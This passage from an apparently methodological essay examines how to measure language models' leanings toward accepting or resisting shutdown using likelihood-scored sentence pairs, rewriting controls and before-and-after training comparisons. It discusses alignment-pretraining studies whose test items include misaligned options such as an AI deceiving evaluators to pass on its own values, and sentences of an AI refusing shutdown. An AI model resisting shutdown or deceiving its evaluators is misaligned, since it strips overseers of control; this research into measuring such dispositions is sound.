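| Single rewrite, starting from B | −29.9 | −29.7 | −0.2 |
| Double rewrite, from either | −29.9 | −30.5 | +0.6 |

The single-rewrite gaps average −2.85, about halfway between the naive and double-rewrite gaps. A still contains the hedge and condition, but its rewrite does not. The double rewrite compares two sentences that have neither the hedge nor the condition, and the apparent lean towards resistance disappears.

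This assumes that the rewriting model makes the same kinds of changes in both directions, which is plausible for typos and vowels but much less so for stance. The rewriting model is usually a commercial chatbot trained to support human oversight. When asked to write that an AI system would refuse to be shut down, it may soften the refusal or add a justification, but it would probably not soften an acceptance. If it wrote "I would probably refuse" and the hedge lowered the log-probability by 5, the double-rewrite gap would be +5.6 instead of +0.6.

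Across a set of pairs, the error is the difference between the two sides in the average effect of unrequested changes. If the rewriting model hedged 40 percent of its refusals and 10 percent of its acceptances, and each hedge lowered the log-probability by 5, the average would fall by 2.0 for refusals and 0.5 for acceptances. The estimate would be 1.5 too favorable to acceptance, and rewriting more pairs would not reduce this error.

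Some of the sentiment rewrites that Reber and colleagues printed show how a text can change when GPT-4o reverses its sentiment and then reverses it back. One original answer called potatoes, okra and other vegetables "popular choices". GPT-4o made the answer negative by calling them "unpopular choices", which changes a fact as well as the tone. When it made the answer positive again, they became "unique and exciting options!" The final pair therefore contrasts an enthusiastic description with a flat denial. In a stance pair, a difference in intensity like this would count towards the stance effect.

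Rewriting also fails if the original takes no stance. One rewrite turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues avoided datasets in which the attribute was often unclear, and a researcher should likewise leave out sentences that take no stance before rewriting the rest.

The assumption of additivity is also riskier here, and double rewriting doesn't correct for interactions between wording and stance.

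### Rewriting an answer in the model's own style

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, combined rewriting with likelihoods to study language models that judge which of two answers to a question is better. Most of these judges favored English answers over answers in other languages, despite a prompt to ignore language. One possible reason is that the judges favor text that is more predictable to them, and English is more predictable to them than other languages. To test this, the researchers needed the probability that each judge model assigned to each answer.

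The answers came from a multiple-choice exam, and exam answers are not phrased the way a chatbot would phrase them. Scoring them directly after the question would give high perplexities, even to correct answers, because of the unfamiliar style. So the researchers first had the judge model answer each question in its own words, without seeing the options. GPT-4.1 then merged the style of this response with the content of the two exam answers. It had to produce two responses that were identical except for the core of the answer, which it marked. Finally, the researchers gave each response back to the judge model and calculated the perplexity of the core alone:

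$$\text{PPL}_{\text{core}} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big)$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens in the core and $|C|$ is their number. The surrounding words affect the score only as context.

One question is what it means for an action to be intrinsically permissible. Both synthesized responses begin with "the action is" and end with "regardless of its consequences". The core of the correct response is "apart from its effects, morally permissible", and the core of the incorrect one is "only because of its effects, morally permissible". The ending contradicts the incorrect core, but it doesn't affect the core's score because the model predicts from left to right and the ending comes later. It would have counted against the incorrect response if the whole sentence had been scored.

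For the judge model M-Prometheus-14B, the correlation between preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so predictability accounted for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation in its choices. Adding the language of the answers to a regression explained more of the variation, with a larger gain for low-resource languages such as Yoruba than for Chinese. The researchers conclude that judges' language bias is not just a preference for predictable text.

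That conclusion depends on how well the rewriting worked. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully remove style mismatches or check GPT-4.1's responses by hand, and that the resulting noise may have made perplexity look less important than it is. The study was designed to explain the judges' choices, so it is not direct evidence that this kind of rewriting makes likelihoods a better measure of content.

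Still, the design suits stance pairs. A researcher could have the base model under test continue a neutral opening several times, use a typical continuation as the frame, and write two versions that differ only in the words that express the stance. The frame would then be in a style the model tends to produce. Base models have no single style of answering, so using several frames would make sense. Dividing by the number of core tokens, as the formula does, also brings back the problems of the mean per token. The two cores in the example have six and seven words, and cores of equal length would avoid the choice between the sum and the mean.

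### The rewriting model's own style

A model that rewrites a text tends to add its own style. In one example from Reber and colleagues, an answer about seafood soup began with "Alright", but both rewrites began with "Certainly!", a typical chatbot opening, although the researchers had asked only for a change of sentiment.

Language models should find machine-written text more probable, because a model that writes a sentence mostly picks words it considers likely. Models trained on similar data will usually find those words likely too. Some detectors of machine-written text therefore look for unusually low perplexity. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judge models favored their own outputs, and a later study suggesting that this may be part of a wider preference for low-perplexity text. The dialect study that used Gemini's rewrites provides similar evidence, but it doesn't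 separate the effect of machine prose from that of dialect. Nobody seems to have measured the advantage of machine-written text for short sentences about values.

Even a small advantage per token could matter. At 0.5 per token, a 12-token machine-written sentence would gain 6, about as much as the gap in the original shutdown pair. So a pair should never compare a person's sentence with a machine's rewrite of it, as the single-rewrite comparison does. If a model rewrites both sentences, most of the advantage cancels.

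Even then, the rewriting model may have a stock way of expressing one stance and not the other. A chatbot has probably produced many sentences about supporting human oversight and few about resisting shutdown, so its compliant rewrites may use fluent set phrases that its defiant rewrites lack. If a base model was trained on recent web pages, its training data may contain those phrases many times. The double rewrite would not remove this difference, because it appears every time the model rewrites a sentence toward the compliant stance.

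The style can also change the kind of speaker the base model predicts. Most chatbots in the training data probably say they accept oversight, so even a perfectly matched pair in a chatbot's style could show a preference for acceptance that would disappear if the sentences were written like a novel or a forum post. Researchers can check for this by repeating the rewrites with models from different developers and with human writers. If the stance effect depends on who did the rewriting, they should report it separately for each.

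### Checking a set of rewrites

The researcher should do most of the checks before scoring, and decide at the start how many rewrites to make of each sentence and what rules to follow in rejecting them.

The researcher can then rerun the surface-only classifier from the audits on the rewritten pairs. If it still predicts the side better than chance, the rewriting has left a difference or added one. Listing the average difference in each feature also helps. *Not significantly different* is a poor standard here, as *A common misapplication of statistical inference* (2016) explains for the matching of words and of groups of people. A significance test depends on the number of items as well as the size of the difference. Suppose the accepting side averages half a token more over 30 pairs, and the difference has a standard deviation of two tokens across pairs. This difference wouldn't be statistically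 significant, but at about 3 per token, it would lower the accepting side's average score by 1.5, which could easily exceed the stance effect. Each average difference multiplied by a plausible $b_k$ is more useful than its statistical significance.

People also need to rate the sentences without knowing which side each one is meant to represent. They can see the sentences one at a time, in random order, and rate the stance of each on a scale from strongly resisting shutdown (negative) to strongly accepting it (positive). Average ratings of +2 and −2 would suggest a fair pair, while +1 and −3 would mean that the rewriting model had paired mild acceptance with strong resistance. The same readers can rate how natural each sentence sounds, which would catch the request to be stopped in the first rewrite of B. Diers's results are a reason to recruit readers from more than one group.

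Researchers can test the whole procedure by planting a confound, like the typos in Reber and colleagues' experiment. They add "probably" to a growing share of the original accepting sentences, have the model rewrite everything again, and recalculate the stance effect. The effect should stay the same, whether the rewriting model deletes the hedges or adds them to both sides. If it changes, the method isn't removing the effect of hedging. This test only covers confounds in the originals. A rewriting model that softens every refusal would still pass, so the classifier and the readers are still necessary.

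Finally, each item needs several rewrites, because any one rewrite may be unusual. Suppose five double rewrites of the shutdown pair gave gaps of +0.9, −0.4, +1.3, +0.2 and −0.5. The average is +0.3 with a standard error of about 0.35, so the results for this item are consistent with no lean, but a researcher who had made only the third rewrite would have reported a clear lean towards acceptance. More rewrites make the estimate for one item more precise, but testing whether the model treats oversight the same way in other situations requires more items.

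## The same pairs scored before and after training

Another approach is to score the same sentences with two versions of a model, one from before some further training and one from after it. Sentence A has the same three extra tokens and the same hedge both times, so their effects might cancel, leaving only the change in the model's stance.

In the additive model, the gap before training is $s + \sum_k b_k d_k$. Training can change the stance effect to $s'$ and the effect of each feature to $b_k'$, but the differences in wording, $d_k$, stay the same because the sentences do. Subtracting the old gap from the new one gives

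$$\text{change in gap} = (s' - s) + \sum_k (b_k' - b_k)\, d_k$$

A wording preference therefore cancels only if training left it alone. The shutdown pair can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose, as before, that each of A's three extra tokens changes the gap by −1.8 and the hedge by a further −1.5:

| | Before training | Training changes only the stance | Training changes only the effect of wording |
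|---|---|---|---|
| Stance effect | +0.6 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Three extra tokens | −5.4 | −5.4 | −4.5 |
| Hedge | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Gap | −6.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |

The gap rises by 1.9 in both cases. In the last column, the model's lean towards accepting shutdown has not changed. The gap rises there only because long, hedged sentences have become more probable, as they might after training on a chatbot's answers.

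### Why wording preferences may not cancel

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues for before-and-after comparisons in which a separate AI model judges the answers. Any biases the judge has cancel if they are the same both times, which is reasonable to assume when nobody retrains the judge. But when researchers score sentences by likelihood, the biases belong to the model under test, and training can change them directly.

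Research on post-training gives a more specific reason for concern. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a language model directly on preference pairs. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the "implicit reward" of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r = \beta\,\big[\log P_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

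where $\beta$ is a constant and the subscripts refer to the model before and after training. Subtracting the implicit reward of sentence B from that of sentence A gives $\beta$ times the change in the gap. So the before-and-after comparison is the same measurement as an implicit reward, apart from the constant.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones, which add a scoring layer to a language model. Even with the same training data, the implicit ones relied more on superficial features of the tokens and often did worse when the wording changed. This finding applies most directly to training on preference pairs, and training on ordinary documents may have different effects.

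Training can also rescale every gap. Laubrock found that post-trained models generally gave more extreme log-odds than their base versions. If training multiplied every gap by 1.5, the shutdown gap would go from −6.3 to about −9.5, which would look like a shift of 3.2 towards resistance. A researcher can check for this by plotting each pair's change against its original gap, because pure rescaling makes the two proportional.

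Counting which sentence scores higher avoids the problem, since rescaling never changes their order. But it makes the original wording matter again, because a pair whose difference starts at −6.3 has to shift by more than 6.3 before the order changes. *Layer of Truth* (2025) uses this method for facts. It tracks the log-likelihood of a correct answer minus that of a false one during continued training on misleading text, and classifies the outcome as "poisoned" when the difference is below zero. Most of its answers are a single token, so wording affects the difference less than it does in a stance pair.

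### A second copy trained on neutral text

A better comparison uses a second copy of the original model, trained on text that has the same format and style but takes no side. If $s^0$ and $b_k^0$ are the effects after this neutral training, the difference between the two trained copies is

$$(s' - s^0) + \sum_k (b_k' - b_k^0)\, d_k$$

The original model's scores cancel out of this comparison. If both kinds of training make hedged sentences more probable by the same amount, that change cancels too. In the last column of the table, the neutral copy would then also have a gap of −4.4, and the apparent shift of 1.9 would disappear.

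Kaplan used a similar control when fine-tuning two open models (training them further on a small dataset). Some copies were trained on subtly harmful medical advice and others on correct medical advice. The harmful advice caused a far larger shift towards self-interested behavior and compliance with harmful requests, a difference that training on medical advice in general can't explain.

Kaplan also ran a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same model and should find no difference. An unchanged model always gives a sentence the same log-probability, so a null test for stance pairs would instead repeat the neutral training with a different random seed. Comparing the resulting models would show how much the gaps change because of the seed alone.

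### Alignment Pretraining

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI systems changes how a model expects an AI to behave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that was about 1 percent synthetic documents. Each document described an AI in a high-stakes situation, the action it took, and why it rejected the alternative. The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Each prompt had eight versions, which combined four phrasings with both option orders.

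They based 2,671 of the questions on articles, blog posts and podcasts, and generated documents about the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices by the base models:

| Synthetic documents | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Aligned AI, throughout training | 9.2 | 5.9 |
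| Aligned AI, only in a short extra stage at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout training | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Misaligned AI, only in a short extra stage at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 |

The models given a short extra training stage allow a true before-and-after comparison. Tice and colleagues trained the finished baseline model on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from earlier training. The two kinds of synthetic document serve as controls for each other because the same instructions produced both, with the chosen and rejected actions swapped. The rates moved in opposite directions, so the fall to 0.9 percent can't be a general effect of training on synthetic documents about AI.

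The model outputs a letter, so the score doesn't include the probability of either option's text. Long options and options with rare words therefore have no direct disadvantage. But both options appear in the prompt, so their style can still influence which letter the model picks.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions. Its instructions required misaligned options that looked "instrumentally appealing or reward-increasing", but did not require options of equal length or similar tone. One question asks an AI how it would design its successor. Both options have 39 words. The aligned one is to give the successor the developers' goals, and it ends with the drawback that the AI's own preferences "may not be preserved in future systems". The misaligned one is to pass on the AI's own values while deceiving evaluators, and it ends with the benefit that this "preserves continuity of purpose across AI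 generations".

This pattern recurs in the 40 sample questions in the appendix. The word "since" introduces a justification in 25 of the misaligned options but only one of the aligned ones. Thirteen aligned options and no misaligned ones contain a concession beginning with "even though", "even if" or "even where".

A model could exploit this by choosing options with "even though" and similar phrases and avoiding options with "since". That rule picks the aligned option in 28 of the 40 questions and gives no answer in the other 12. A model that followed it and guessed randomly on those 12 would choose the misaligned option 15 percent of the time overall. The rule would probably do worse on the full test, because it comes from these same 40 questions. The documents could teach such a rule, since they describe aligned AIs accepting downsides. In one of them, an AI that reports a security flaw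 treats the resulting audit as "an acceptable cost".

The textbook questions do not rule this out. Misaligned choices on them fell from 40 to 6 percent without any matching documents, which shows that the model had not just memorized what an AI does in each scenario. But Claude wrote these questions too, and the pattern is nearly as common in them. Among the 20 textbook samples, "since" appears in 12 misaligned options and a concession in 6 aligned ones, compared with 13 and 7 among the 20 article samples. A learned preference for concessions would carry over to the textbook questions as easily as a learned preference for oversight would.

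These few words alone can't easily explain some of the results. A rate of 0.9 percent is far below 15 percent, so the model must have used other cues or the content itself. The aligned documents also lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy on TRAIT, a personality test written by other researchers. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, the models made substantially more misaligned choices on the team's own test, even though the training text looked nothing like the test questions. Together, these results make it likely that much of the change concerns content.

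A direct test would swap the clauses. The aligned option could say that the successor should have the developers' goals "since this keeps future systems reliable", and the misaligned one that it should have the AI's own values "even though the developers would object". If the model still chose the aligned option about 91 percent of the time, the concessions would not explain its preference. Conceding a drawback is arguably part of accepting oversight, but a researcher who relies on that argument should say so in advance, and it's hard to argue the same for the word "since".

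Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because of the cost, and their standard errors reflect variation between prompts. Nobody knows how much the results of a second training run would differ. That hardly matters for a fall from 45 to 9 percent, but it makes the rise from 45 to 51 percent hard to interpret. The difference between the two base models reversed after identical post-training. With no system prompt, the model trained throughout on text about misaligned AI then made fewer misaligned choices than the baseline (27 against 35 percent).

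### Training on beliefs about the self

Wu and colleagues scored the replies themselves, which is closer to scoring stance pairs. Their ten models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. However, all ten were instruction-tuned, so the results may not hold for base models.

Wu and colleagues used three negative beliefs (worthless, unlovable and incapable) and their opposites, drawn from Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioral therapy. In that model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them. For each belief, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original model, on about 343 immediate reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote the reactions, using the same events for all six beliefs.

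They then scored six replies to each of their 96 situations, one reply for each belief, by log-likelihood per token. The main results cover 60 situations with questions about coping, memory, or other topics besides an immediate reaction. Training on a belief raised the share of replies expressing it by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7 percent.

The replies within each situation were similar in length, and nine clinicians who did not know the intended beliefs identified them correctly 79.5 percent of the time. The main remaining surface confound is sentiment, which the study calls valence. A model trained on gloomy reactions might favor every gloomy reply, whatever belief it expresses.

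Wu and colleagues tested this by predicting the changes in each model from the changes in the other nine. Valence alone explained 30 percent of the variance in the held-out model, and adding the trained belief raised this to 40 percent. So a general change in tone accounts for much of the predictable shift, but the particular belief also matters. Among replies with the same valence as the training text, the models chose the trained belief 46 to 52 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if only tone mattered. "Unlovable" was an exception, because training on it raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

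The neutral control gave the clearest evidence that training shifts preferences nobody intended to change. Wu and colleagues trained adapters for three of the models on emotionally neutral replies to the same events. Choices of "worthy" rose by 24.4 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 13.9 in Qwen3-8B and 15.6 in Gemma-4-E4B. The neutral text was not written to express any belief about worth, so the most likely explanation is that the "worthy" replies sounded more like it than the other replies did. Adapters trained on "worthy" reactions exceeded the neutral ones by only 5.0 to 16.7 points. Without the neutral control, their whole rise would have looked like an effect of the belief.

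However, the control is informative only for individual beliefs, because it can't change the average over all six. The model picks exactly one reply per situation, so any rise in "worthy" means an equal total fall across the other five. The neutral changes therefore sum to zero, and subtracting them leaves the average shift unchanged.

Another experiment kept the training sentences the same and changed how they were presented. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were presented as the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were presented as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were presented as examples on a therapy worksheet. The models learned to predict the sentences about equally well in each case. The sentences' wording therefore can't explain the difference between 22.0 and 11.2, though it could explain the remaining 11.2 points.

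Subtracting each reply's score after the neutral prompt "Say something" reduced the average shift in Llama-3.1-8B from about 22 points to 6.1, and the remaining shift was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of the training's effect was therefore to make certain replies more probable whatever the question. Wu and colleagues conclude that the belief is largely independent of the situation. A learned preference for certain phrasings would produce the same result, so the subtraction can't show which explanation is right.

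In their tests on factual questions, models trained to express incapability chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to express capability, on questions that both answered correctly when that option was absent. Copied wording is a poor explanation for this pattern, because the phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies. It also appeared in 5 of the "worthless" replies, yet training on those had a smaller effect.

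### The change and the starting point

With a suitable neutral control, a before-and-after comparison can show that training changed a model's disposition, and in which direction. It can't show the model's absolute leaning, because the comparison subtracts the original stance effect $s$. A rise of 1.9 in the shutdown pair could take a model from −3.0 to −1.1, so that it still leans towards resistance, or from +0.6 to +2.5.

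A model's absolute leaning can be unstable before training. In Wu and colleagues' study, the belief chosen most often changed with the system prompt in six of the ten untrained models. Llama-3.3-70B most often chose "incapable" (23 percent of situations) when the prompt described an ordinary person talking with a counselor, and "worthy" (30 percent) when there was no system prompt. After training, however, the trained belief was more common than chance among replies of the same valence in every model, under all three prompts the researchers tried.

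The baseline model's score of 45 percent in Tice and colleagues' study is similarly hard to interpret. A model that chose by position alone would score exactly 50 percent after averaging over both orders, and the baseline had the strongest position preference of their base models. Its score may therefore reflect a nearly even preference between the two actions, or choices often based on position regardless of the actions.
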